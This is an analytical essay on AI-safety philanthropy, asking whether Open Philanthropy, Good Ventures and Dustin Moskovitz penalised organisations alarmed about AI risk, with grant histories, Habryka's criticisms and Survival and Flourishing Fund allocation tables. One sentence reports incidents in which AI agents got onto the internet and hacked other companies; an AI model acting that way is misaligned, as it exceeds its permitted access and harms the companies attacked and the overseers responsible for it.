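By the end of 2025 MIRI did need money. MIRI (2025) reported that it expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserve after spending about $7.1 million. Its central estimate for its 2026 budget was $8 million, so it was $6 million short of its target of two years' reserves. It opened its first fundraiser since 2019 to close the gap.

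MIRI was also making its most alarming case yet, to its largest audience. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They wrote that if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth would die. They also argued that people could still prevent this by not building it. This made the book less despairing than the "Death with Dignity" post, but its prediction of what would happen if the race continued was no less certain.

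Individual donors gave about $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, for a total of $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes this as its largest fundraiser, although it reached only 57% of the goal. More than two-thirds of the individual donations arrived on or after Christmas Day.

About 350 people gave, almost exactly as many as in the 2018 fundraiser, but they gave nearly twice as much. More than half were new donors. The book and its authors' interviews, which drew millions of views, had neither driven small donors away nor brought MIRI many more of them.

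Two bigger gifts followed. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, gave $10 million. For comparison, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) puts the foundation's share of the 2020 grant at $6,243,750. MIRI said all the new money had roughly tripled its reserves.

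### What did Moskovitz's gift change?

MIRI's announcement gives no reason for the gift, and Moskovitz doesn't appear to have published one. His views a few months earlier would have led few people to predict it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he pointed out that he had not signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and described the people who wanted one as a particular subgroup of effective altruists. He said Yudkowsky was making "a lot of very confident statements" and considered Open Philanthropy more measured in its rhetoric.

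He nonetheless thought powerful AI might come soon, called the technology really dangerous and expected something pretty bad to happen. Years before, he had dismissed such fears as science fiction because he assumed developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and shut it down if something went wrong, an assumption he now thought had been foolish.

Moskovitz may have come round to MIRI's view over the winter, or he may have still thought Yudkowsky overconfident and paid for the message anyway. Someone who puts the risk far below Yudkowsky's figure can still want companies to slow down and value an organisation that argues well for it. Moskovitz did want a slowdown by November 2026. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes him telling The New York Times that month that "A.I. is moving too fast" and that Anthropic and everyone else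 at the frontier should stop racing. He said this most of a year after the gift, so it is only weak evidence of why he made it.

The gift is strong evidence against Moskovitz having a fixed aversion to alarm. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a donor with such an aversion had a 1% chance of giving MIRI $10 million that winter and a donor without one had a 5% chance. If the odds of a fixed aversion were even before the gift, the probability would then fall to about 17%. A large gift is far more informative here than a missing grant, because hardly anyone gives MIRI $10 million, while many funders with nothing against MIRI gave it nothing.

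Moskovitz also let MIRI name him, although he had previously been careful about what he was seen to support. If he had been ashamed of the connection, he could have stayed anonymous, as the donor of the $2.9 million did. By the end of 2024, the year Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, he had objected to norms of discussion that he traced to the rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, and had written that he could at least control "whether I fuel it". His complaint was about how people argued, and his later gift suggests that the complaint didn't amount to a permanent ban on funding Yudkowsky's own organisation.

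The gift would also be consistent with an aversion that existed in 2022 and had faded by 2026. Being associated with MIRI had become much less awkward by then. In a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) list the book's admirers, from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and recall that a congressman held it up in Congress in January 2026. A donor who had once avoided MIRI because respectable people thought it eccentric could have given in 2026 without changing his own attitude to alarm. The post also describes incidents from that summer in which AI agents got onto the internet and hacked other companies, but these came too late to have influenced the gift.

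The gift also supported different work from the earlier grants. MIRI announced no restriction on it, but its projected budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of which was on governance, with only a small amount of technical work remaining. The gift is therefore not evidence of what Moskovitz, or anyone at Open Philanthropy, thought of the research that the earlier grants had supported. A funder who considered MIRI's mathematics a poor investment in 2022 could still have considered its publicity worth funding in 2026.

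MIRI also did not have to soften its message to get the money or after getting it. In October 2026, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, by then MIRI's president, thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction and planned to show its film in cinemas. One viewer, rcc (2026), wrote in *rcc's Shortform* that they were glad MIRI was investing in communications but complained that the film never explained why superintelligence would threaten anyone. A funder who shared that complaint might reject such a campaign while agreeing entirely with its message.

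The gift is least informative about the views of the staff who recommended grants. They may have been keen on MIRI in 2026, opposed to it, or never consulted. MIRI named Moskovitz as the donor, not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called. He had told Stratechery that he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but hadn't had time to argue his side while running his software company, Asana. He stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025, partly to spend more time on AI safety.

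## Do donor preferences and reputation explain other refusals?

Before Moskovitz's gift, Open Philanthropy's staff had to recommend each grant to MIRI, and a donor had to agree to pay it. Good Ventures has given away more than $5 billion but has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Moskovitz and Tuna rely on Coefficient Giving to find and investigate grants.

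When someone reports that Open Philanthropy declined a project, the staff may have thought it wasn't worth recommending, liked it but failed to get the donor's agreement, or never examined it because they knew the donor wouldn't pay. Staff who haven't examined a project have no view of its research, and a donor can turn down research that both he and the staff admire.

Outsiders have trouble seeing how a donor's preferences affect refusals. Suppose 100 organisations with ties to an unpopular community apply for grants, along with 100 others, and the staff consider 40 in each group worth funding. The donor would fund 36 of the 40 unconnected organisations but only 18 of the 40 connected ones. Once the staff know the donor's preferences, they will probably stop recommending organisations the donor would reject. The donor then never rejects anything, and the staff appear to consider only half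 as many connected organisations worth funding as unconnected ones.

### The 2024 exits

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had expanded quickly and felt overextended, because each new cause took its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more "bought in" to. It said that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

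Taken literally, that rules out a low judgment of the research's quality. But people usually feel less bought in to work they consider less valuable, and one commenter suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying the work seemed less valuable.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. He expected to set a higher bar for recommendations that would take up Good Ventures' limited attention, and he thought his staff would disagree about how harmful the new constraints were. One commenter who had talked to people close to Open Philanthropy's leadership suspected that some of its leaders, and not only Good Ventures, wanted to drop these areas.

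Good Ventures did not publish a list of the work it would stop funding, so grantees and critics compiled one. Much of it comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider funding some of this work after all.

| Area | Good Ventures' position in 2024, as people reported it | October 2025 |
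|---|---|---|
| Wild animals and farmed invertebrates | leaving | no change announced |
| Building the rationalist community | leaving | no change announced |
| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | leaving | no change announced |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern) | would not start funding it | open to recommendations |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | not the right funder for some of it | a wider range, case by case |
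| Macrostrategy (research on civilisation's long-run future) | Habryka guessed that most grants were impossible | case by case |

A high estimate of AI risk doesn't put an organisation into any of these categories. Moskovitz said at the time that AI safety deserved more of his attention, so it seems unlikely that the exits were a retreat from people worried about AI.

### Moskovitz's account

Moskovitz answered questions about the decision at length in the online discussion that followed. He generally believed all the work was valuable, at least in expectation. But every cause also drew on resources other than money, and he named energy, attention, stress and political influence as "more finite than capital".

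He minded these burdens most when he wasn't convinced of the cause. Insect welfare was cheap to fund, but after long thought he was still not convinced that it should come before the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He also worried about retribution for his work in national politics, but he put up with that because he believed in the work.

Delegating decisions had not protected Moskovitz's reputation. In 2019 his foundation made a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz said he hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city associated the two men, and a public clarification helped only a little. He concluded that people would hold him responsible for whatever his money led to, however many intermediaries he used.

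Habryka guessed that the real issue was work that might hurt Moskovitz's and Tuna's reputations or seem weird in other damaging ways. Moskovitz at first called this basically right. He added that research on digital minds might lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew the comment because readers thought he was talking only about public relations. Someone who wants people to take AI risk seriously would share the worry he had described, that the risk would look like science fiction.

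Publicity was only one reason Moskovitz distrusted the rationalist community. Rationalists value "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from its holder's reputation and other opinions. Moskovitz thought this had become a kind of purity test, and that the community welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both unpopular and true. He didn't want to learn that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

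He had first tried to cut only the grants that caused trouble, but he couldn't predict which ones would. He said he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. So he excluded whole categories, knowing he would lose some good projects. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

By saying this, Moskovitz was telling applicants that he might turn them down even when he expected their work to do good. He also accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect, relying on Habryka's impression of how people around Open Philanthropy felt. He hadn't intended that effect and said he would try to reduce it. None of the reasons he gave was that an applicant thought catastrophe too likely.

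### Habryka's list

Habryka thought the announcement misdescribed the change. When a funder leaves a cause, an organisation that works on several causes can normally still get money for the others. Habryka said several Open Philanthropy staff had told him this policy was more like a blacklist. An organisation that did more than a little work in an excluded area could lose all its Good Ventures funding, including for AI safety. Moskovitz replied that he had needed to use broad strokes.

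Lightcone was Habryka's main example, but Open Philanthropy's staff may have lost interest in it as well as the donor. The year before Good Ventures announced its exits, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended money for LessWrong and an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Habryka recalls that after six months of delays the staff told him they weren't interested in anything except LessWrong, without having asked how much the other projects would cost. He says Moskovitz became more concerned about reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. The staff may have anticipated that concern, or they may have thought little of the projects.

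During the 2024 US election campaign Habryka made a much broader claim. He wrote that there might no longer be a single organisation he had historically been excited about that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. His examples included:

- MIRI;
- the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford;
- the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning;
- the Long-Term Future Fund;
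- SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes for talented teenagers.

He added a long list of people he thought could not get money either. He wrote that to be funded, a person now had to seem unlikely to cause bad publicity, say anything weird or controversial, or become a political opponent. In his account, Open Philanthropy would never state these conditions, and people who did not pick up on them would receive less and less money.

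Habryka called all this speculation about people who had reasons to conceal what they were doing. He was quite confident of the broad trend but thought he was more likely than usual to be wrong. He was also unsure about Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and gave even odds that Buck Shlegeris, who leads it, was unfundable.

Habryka conceded other exceptions. Open Philanthropy had fairly recently funded AI Impacts and FAR AI, two research groups he thought were good. Paul Christiano could very likely get money but had been avoiding it because of conflicts of interest. Habryka later added that Carl Shulman, another early researcher on AI risk, could probably get funding too. He also explained that by "unable to get funding" he meant unable to get it for the work a person considered most important, which is a much weaker claim.

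Other people objected to parts of the list. One early safety researcher said it was obviously false that none of the field's founders could get funding, since many of them worked for AI companies or governments and no longer needed it. Another commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy just didn't fund much technical research, because its website listed only two technical grantmakers. Habryka agreed that people often overlook this, although he estimated that its technical safety grants came to about $50 million a year.

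A third critic found it misleading to say that the Future of Humanity Institute couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy, which had been one of its biggest funders. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy had since changed, and that he meant it would no longer fund the institute. Nobody could test this claim because the institute no longer existed.

Habryka had also claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work "even slightly right of center". The leader of another organisation replied only that this was false. Someone else cited a 2021 grant to a criminal-justice programme at the American Conservative Union, but the grant predated the change Habryka was describing. Muehlhauser later confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so the restriction was real but narrower than Habryka had claimed.

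Habryka's list fits poorly with the idea that Open Philanthropy and its donor were punishing alarm about AI. It includes Yudkowsky, but also Joe Carlsmith, whose report for Open Philanthropy put the risk at roughly 5%, and the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued for years against Yudkowsky's predictions of a sudden AI takeover. Dislike of alarm alone would not explain excluding Hanson, but a donor who wanted to avoid controversy or the rationalist community might exclude all three.

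The list is weaker evidence that association with the rationalist community caused the exclusions. Habryka belongs to that community and started from organisations and thinkers he admired, so most of them would have had ties to it whatever the reason for their exclusion. He was also mostly guessing what would happen if they applied.

According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on the list in 2022, directly or indirectly. Most of them had been publicly associated with the same ideas for years, so something else must have changed if they had become unfundable by 2024. One possible explanation is the collapse of FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major effective altruist donor, and Moskovitz complained that outsiders now saw Moskovitz himself as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. One commenter suggested another explanation, Karnofsky's departure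 from Open Philanthropy's leadership. Both events happened too late to explain why MIRI had no renewal by early 2022.

A later commenter thought Habryka had made a moral disagreement sound like vanity. The commenter, who admitted to knowing little of the background, guessed that Moskovitz considered some views in the rationalist community racist and didn't want to support them even indirectly. A donor protecting a reputation might still give anonymously, but one with a moral objection would refuse to make even a secret grant. Moskovitz's remark about paying for a platform fits the moral explanation at least as well as the reputational one.

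### Muehlhauser's reply

In November 2024, Muehlhauser responded to what he called misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks. He wrote that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined", and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. He said his colleagues very often considered the work good and important but turned it down because another organisation was better placed to fund it, or because they had other priorities that quarter.

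The staff also advised more than 20 other philanthropists. In the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from these donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures, their main donor, had recently stopped funding. This is good evidence that the staff and Good Ventures had different views on funding these groups.

Habryka doubted that this made much difference. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and thought the other donors rejected most of the staff's recommendations. Muehlhauser agreed that those donors rejected most recommendations but said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his own team.

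Later figures support Muehlhauser on this point. In his annual letter for 2025, Berger wrote that total giving had grown by over 50% to more than $1 billion, and that money from donors other than Good Ventures had more than doubled to over $200 million. Those donors therefore probably supplied about 15% of the total in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Habryka had wanted to leave out money those donors would have given anyway, and doing so could bring the 2024 figure closer to his. Either way, an organisation that Good Ventures won't fund has lost access to most of the money.

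Muehlhauser also wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental matters, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. This is evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerates people who are much less worried about AI than it is. It is weaker evidence that it tolerates people who are much more worried, the group the critics have in mind.

His remarks about AI companies are more relevant. He thought the companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people at the organisations he funded criticised them too rarely. He had also long feared superintelligence himself, so he had little reason to mark an applicant down for being alarmed or for saying so loudly. But he could only recommend grants, and Habryka thought that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz in particular could hurt an applicant's chances.

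Muehlhauser was right that outsiders can learn very little from one refusal, but they can learn more from a pattern. If a donor turned down twenty groups that had nothing in common except one controversial affiliation, a lack of staff time would not be a believable explanation for all twenty refusals.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The October 2025 announcement reversed Good Ventures' position on digital minds, the subject Moskovitz had used to illustrate how a grant could harm the reputation of AI safety. Open Philanthropy didn't consider the changes a huge update, because it was already sending more work to other donors. But the changes show that Good Ventures hadn't permanently excluded everything on the 2024 list.

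The change in Moskovitz's relationship with Lightcone was more surprising. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (July 2026) introduced a platform where donors can follow the advice of independent evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka himself. The tentative list of first-round donors included Moskovitz, for about $5 million, with $10 million planned over the first year if the round went well.

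Donors on the platform rank the projects or evaluators they want to fund. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, and no donor can veto another's grants. Moskovitz could therefore use the platform without giving any money to projects that Yudkowsky or Soares recommended. But Lightcone charges a fee of up to 3%, so $5 million in grants would bring it as much as $150,000. A donor still determined to avoid any association with Lightcone seems unlikely to agree to pay that.

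The platform also lets Moskovitz choose evaluators other than Coefficient Giving's staff, whose judgment he had said he didn't fully trust. A group that those staff turn down may now have another way to reach the same donor. Coefficient Giving has also sought new grantees by opening Project Tailwind in 2026, which invites founders to build institutions around AI safety problems that nobody is responsible for. The founders it chooses will be better evidence of its preferences than the invitation is.

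### When embarrassment is an alarm penalty

A donor who drops an organisation to protect his reputation directly penalises alarm only if the alarm is what embarrasses him. Suppose he drops it because journalists mock its prediction that everyone will die. The organisation has lost money because of its stated risk level, which is a direct penalty even if he privately thinks the prediction is correct. If he drops it because of a speaker at one of its events, there is no direct penalty, since he would also have dropped an organisation that hosted the same speaker but said the risk was low.

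A donor who refuses applicants because of their associations can still produce a large gap between alarmed and other applicants. Suppose he funds no one from a particular community and 40% of everyone else, and that 60 of 100 alarmed organisations belong to that community, compared with 10 of 100 others. Then 16 alarmed organisations and 36 others win grants, although he never looks at anyone's risk estimate. If people joined the community because they were already alarmed and wanted company, these refusals are part of the total penalty for alarm. If they became alarmed by reading what the community wrote, membership came first and is a confounder. Both must be common among rationalists, given Yudkowsky's role in their community.

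Blunt public warnings are harder to classify because the warning is both the organisation's work and its statement of risk. Habryka guessed that Good Ventures would not fund most broad public communication about AI unless the applicant's message closely matched Open Philanthropy's goals. He also thought a grantee could safely mix praise and criticism of Anthropic, but would risk its funding by telling the company to stop.

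Another critic accused Open Philanthropy more directly, claiming to have seen it try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. This critic did not object to some political caution, or to Open Philanthropy dropping parts of the rationalist community. They expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the messengers were too inexperienced and might do harm, and they accepted that few people understood both AI risk and policy. They also thought the blocking had become less severe.

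If Open Philanthropy really objected to inexperience, it would have welcomed the same warning from a seasoned official and discouraged a novice with a milder message. If it objected to the warning itself, it would have discouraged the official and welcomed the novice. The critic named no cases, so outsiders can't check which happened.

A donor may also object to overconfidence, as Moskovitz did in Yudkowsky's case. This objection can't apply equally to all risk estimates, even though it sounds like an objection to manner. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely can say so and sound modest, but someone who thinks it is 99% or 1% likely will sound confident however politely they put it. A donor who is penalising certainty will mark down both of those estimates, so one who marks down only the 99% is penalising alarm.

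A researcher could avoid a direct penalty for high risk estimates by stating a lower one, but that wouldn't help with a donor who wants to avoid a community. The researcher would instead be tempted to stay away from the community's events, write somewhere other than LessWrong and stop collaborating with the people there.

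## What do comparisons between similar grantees show?

Arguments about whether a group's alarm about AI risk affects its funding usually rely on examples. Critics of Open Philanthropy cite MIRI, and its defenders can point to some other well-funded group that expects a catastrophe. Neither example settles much, because these organisations also differ in what they study, how much they publish and how much funding they need.

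A fair comparison would need two organisations that meet all of these conditions:

- One funder made both decisions, at about the same time.
- The two were of similar size and needed money about equally.
- Both applied.
- One was more alarmed than the other, but their agendas, openness and output were alike.

Because of the last condition, the comparison can detect only a direct penalty, not a total one. No pair among the best-known AI safety grantees meets all four conditions, but a few come close enough to be worth examining.

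### Alarmed and less alarmed grantees

Besides MIRI, four organisations have a public funding record and a leader or staff who gave a dated estimate of the risk.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that his probability of doom was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Conjecture, a London company, surveyed its staff in April 2023, and their median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from uncontrolled AI was 70%. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in estimates he published the same month.

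The table sets these estimates beside what Open Philanthropy gave each group.

| | Conventional or easily checked work | Unusual, theoretical or private work |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Center for AI Safety (above 80%, 2023): about $12.5 million, 2022 to 2023. AI Futures Project (70%, 2024): no Open Philanthropy grant named in its 2025 funding update | MIRI (catastrophe near certain if the race continues, 2025): about $14.6 million in general support, 2016 to 2020. Conjecture (70%, 2023): about $1.1 million, all for training programmes, 2022 to 2025 |
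| Less alarmed | No well-documented case | Alignment Research Center (22%, 2023): about $1.5 million, 2022 |

The four percentages are estimates of different things. Christiano also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which is much closer to the others' figures. A leader's estimate may also differ from what the organisation tells funders. The AI Futures Project says plausible outcomes include extreme concentration of power, global catastrophe, or "progress and flourishing", which is much milder than its director's 70%.

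FAR.AI, a technical research group, is a plausible candidate for the empty cell. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving among the group's principal supporters and describes plans to double its research staff to more than 30. But the announcement includes no estimate of the risk, and a group can do conventional research while privately believing the risk is very high.

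### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety's grants are the best evidence against a general aversion to funding groups that are alarmed about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records the first, $5,160,000 in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* added $1,433,000 in February 2023 for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* added $4,025,729 in April. With one more grant in October 2023, the Center received nearly as much in a year as MIRI had received in general-support grants since 2016.

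Critics would point to the October grant. Open Philanthropy, the Center's main funder, called it an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations, and gave no reason for leaving. In May, five months earlier, the Center had become more prominent as a source of warnings when it published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

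Comparing an organisation with its own past is in some ways better than comparing two organisations, because the founders and history stay the same. But the Center's work changed along with the volume of its warnings. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy described that work as technical research and field-building (recruiting and training people for AI safety). By April 2023, the description included advocacy. Open Philanthropy still gave $4 million that month, so advocacy alone didn't deter it. It may, however, have liked the later advocacy less, or expected an organisation that had become famous to find other donors.

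Like the Center, Lightcone was losing Open Philanthropy's support. Its 2023 funding from Open Philanthropy was partly an exit grant, and Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, a page in a grants database, lists a $3 million grant to Lightcone in the same month. Open Philanthropy may have been dropping organisations alarmed about AI risk, but it is equally possible that staff were reviewing all grantees against the higher funding bar they had adopted after FTX collapsed.

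### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's record is easier to misread. A Manifund grantmaker who approved its fundraising page in 2025 expected Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to fund it amply. That September the AI Futures Project (2025) reported $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, without mentioning Open Philanthropy. It said this money filled most of its funding gap.

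The AI Futures Project hasn't said that it applied. It had asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million and already had about $4.5 million, so someone counting grants could be wrong to record a refusal. Some of the private donors may even have been among the philanthropists whom Open Philanthropy's staff advise.

The AI Futures Project also belongs in the left-hand column only because its work is public. Although scenario forecasting isn't conventional research, a donor can read *AI 2027* in an afternoon and judge its quality, which nobody could do with MIRI's private research in 2019.

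### The theoretical groups

The Alignment Research Center and MIRI both did theoretical research, and Christiano's estimate of the risk was far lower than Yudkowsky's. If Open Philanthropy favoured theorists with lower risk estimates, the Alignment Research Center should have been well funded. It received $265,000 in March 2022 and then, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, $1,250,000 over two years. The second grant came to $625,000 a year, about a sixth of what MIRI was getting annually under its 2020 grant alone.

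The comparison fails because the grantees differed in how much money they needed and whether they applied for it. The Alignment Research Center was new and small, and it avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest, so its low total may reflect its own choice.

The agendas also differed more than the word "theoretical" suggests. Open Philanthropy wrote that the Alignment Research Center was looking for strategies that industry could adopt today and scale to future machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that MIRI's agenda would help with such systems. A funder with no view on the level of risk could have preferred the Alignment Research Center's agenda for that reason.

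Unlike the Alignment Research Center, Conjecture shared most of MIRI's unusual features. Its staff were alarmed about AI risk, and in 2022 it adopted a policy restricting who could see potentially dangerous research. Open Philanthropy gave it $457,380 that October to host a London extension of MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, and another $245,000 the following April. Open Philanthropy then paid it $223,569 to host a machine learning course, and Longterm Wiki lists $223,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp in June 2025.

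None of this money was for Conjecture's own research. Open Philanthropy may have trusted Conjecture to run an office and look after students but thought little of its research. Or Conjecture may never have asked for research money, because it was a company with venture investors. In either case, Open Philanthropy was willing to associate itself publicly with an organisation alarmed about AI risk, and to send it young researchers who might come to share that alarm.

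Considering Conjecture alongside MIRI doesn't help separate the rival explanations. Both groups were alarmed about AI risk, had unusual research agendas and were secretive about their results, so a funder that disliked any one of these traits would have treated them alike. Telling the explanations apart would require an alarmed group with an unusual agenda and open results, or a calm group with secret results.

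### New groups with little to show

Redwood Research and Ought can't go in the table, because their grant pages don't record what either group thought of the risk. They are still useful for checking whether Open Philanthropy insisted on a track record.

It didn't insist on one from Redwood. In 2021, Open Philanthropy called Redwood "a new research institution" and recommended four grants to it totalling $9,420,000. Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 investigation of MIRI, also investigated these grants, which together were about nineteen times MIRI's first grant. Open Philanthropy followed them with $10,700,000 over 18 months in August 2022 and $5,300,000 in 2023.

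Redwood, a newcomer, received much more than MIRI, and critics could fairly ask why. Open Philanthropy made the Redwood decision five years after the MIRI one. In 2016, it had only just begun funding AI safety and was unsure how much money the field could absorb. Redwood's stated purpose was also to reduce global catastrophic risks, so its leaders may have been worried about AI too.

General support for Redwood then seems to have stopped, as it had for MIRI. Habryka guessed in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund Redwood. Longterm Wiki lists a $1.1 million grant to Redwood in May 2025 for research collaborations, but doesn't name the funder. If the money came from Open Philanthropy, Habryka's guess was wrong or out of date by then.

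Ought is a closer match to MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Ought received $525,000 in May 2018, almost the same as MIRI's first grant. Daniel Dewey, who had evaluated MIRI's research, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy described Ought as a new organisation that wanted to "leverage machine learning to help people think", and expected the money to help it hire up to three people.

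In 2020 the same committee set the grant amounts for MIRI and Ought. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* reports a grant of $1,593,333 and explains the amount in almost the same words as MIRI's $7,703,750. The committee therefore used the same method for both and gave MIRI, which is known for its alarm about AI and its secrecy, nearly five times as much as Ought. That would be odd if the committee strongly disliked alarm. However, MIRI was much larger, and Ought may have received a bigger share of what it asked for.

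Christiano appears repeatedly on the less alarmed side of these comparisons. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI, personally gave Ought a grant alongside Open Philanthropy's first one, and founded the Alignment Research Center. Funders find it easier to trust people they have worked with. If the less alarmed organisations also tend to be the ones whose founders the funder knows, a preference for familiar people will look like a preference for less alarmed ones, and there are too few grantees to tell which it is.

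### How easily chance produces a gap

Even perfectly matched organisations would prove little in such small numbers. Take eight applicants of equal merit, four of them alarmed, and a funder that draws lots to choose four winners. There are 70 possible sets of winners. In 4 × 4 = 16 of them, exactly one winner is alarmed, because there are four ways to choose that winner and four ways to choose three of the others. In one further set, no winner is alarmed. The chance of a result at least this unfavourable to the alarmed applicants is therefore

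(16 + 1) / 70 ≈ 24%.

With four applicants on each side, a success rate of 25% for alarmed organisations and 75% for the rest is weak evidence of bias, because a lottery would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about a quarter of the time. At the same success rates, that probability falls to 6.6% with eight applicants on each side and 2% with twelve, at which point chance would be a poor explanation.

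These percentages measure how often a fair lottery would produce the result, which is different from the probability that the funder is fair. A reader who already had good evidence of a penalty could still believe in it after seeing a result that chance would produce 24% of the time.

The table of real organisations is weaker evidence than the invented example. Open Philanthropy funded three of the four alarmed organisations and the only less alarmed one. If it had picked one of the five at random to leave unfunded, there would have been an 80% chance of picking an alarmed one.

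People also tend to notice the organisations that lost funding. If each of twenty alarmed grantees independently had a 10% chance of losing its funding in a given year for some ordinary reason, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did, and everybody would then cite that one as the example. MIRI is famous partly for its views and partly for its history with Open Philanthropy, so it isn't a random draw from alarmed organisations.

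### One applicant, several judges

An observer can also compare how different funders treat the same applicant. After Open Philanthropy's exit grant, the Center for AI Safety turned to Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $1,146,000 for the center and another $1,621,000 for its separate action fund.

Since the applicant was the same, its quality can't fully explain why one funder stopped supporting it and another started. But the funders differ in budget and priorities, and probably in how they see the risk, so their decisions may reflect a judgment about relevance rather than a penalty.

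The Fund's own procedure allows a finer comparison, because it asks several people to value the same applicant. It calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn appoints recommenders, twelve in each of the 2024 and 2025 rounds. For each application, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much good every extra dollar would do. In an earlier version of the process, a recommender fixed the curve with three settings:

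- the value of the first dollar;
- the number of dollars the applicant could use at all;
- how the value fell between those two points.

The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn draws his own curves, which show how much he wants to defer to each recommender as that recommender allocates more money. Software combines all the curves. The earlier version gave each recommender a simulated budget and had them take turns awarding $1,000 to whichever applicant they valued most at that moment. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

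Unlike in a vote, an applicant can receive a large grant if one recommender in six strongly favors it and the other five would give it nothing, because the money can come from that recommender's share. A single hostile recommender therefore does less harm than on a committee that averages its members' preferred grants. The recent rounds did include some averaging, through a simulated thirteenth recommender whose curves were the mean of everyone else's.

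The Fund publishes how much money came from each of three panels, called tracks, but not the individual curves. Six recommenders sat on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The table shows thousands of dollars and combines the 2024 figures with those in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Applicant | Year | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
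|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2024 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| MIRI | 2025 | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2024 | 1,050 | 19 | 0 | 77 | 1,146 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2025 | 210 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 289 |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 71 | 352 | 0 | 82 | 505 |
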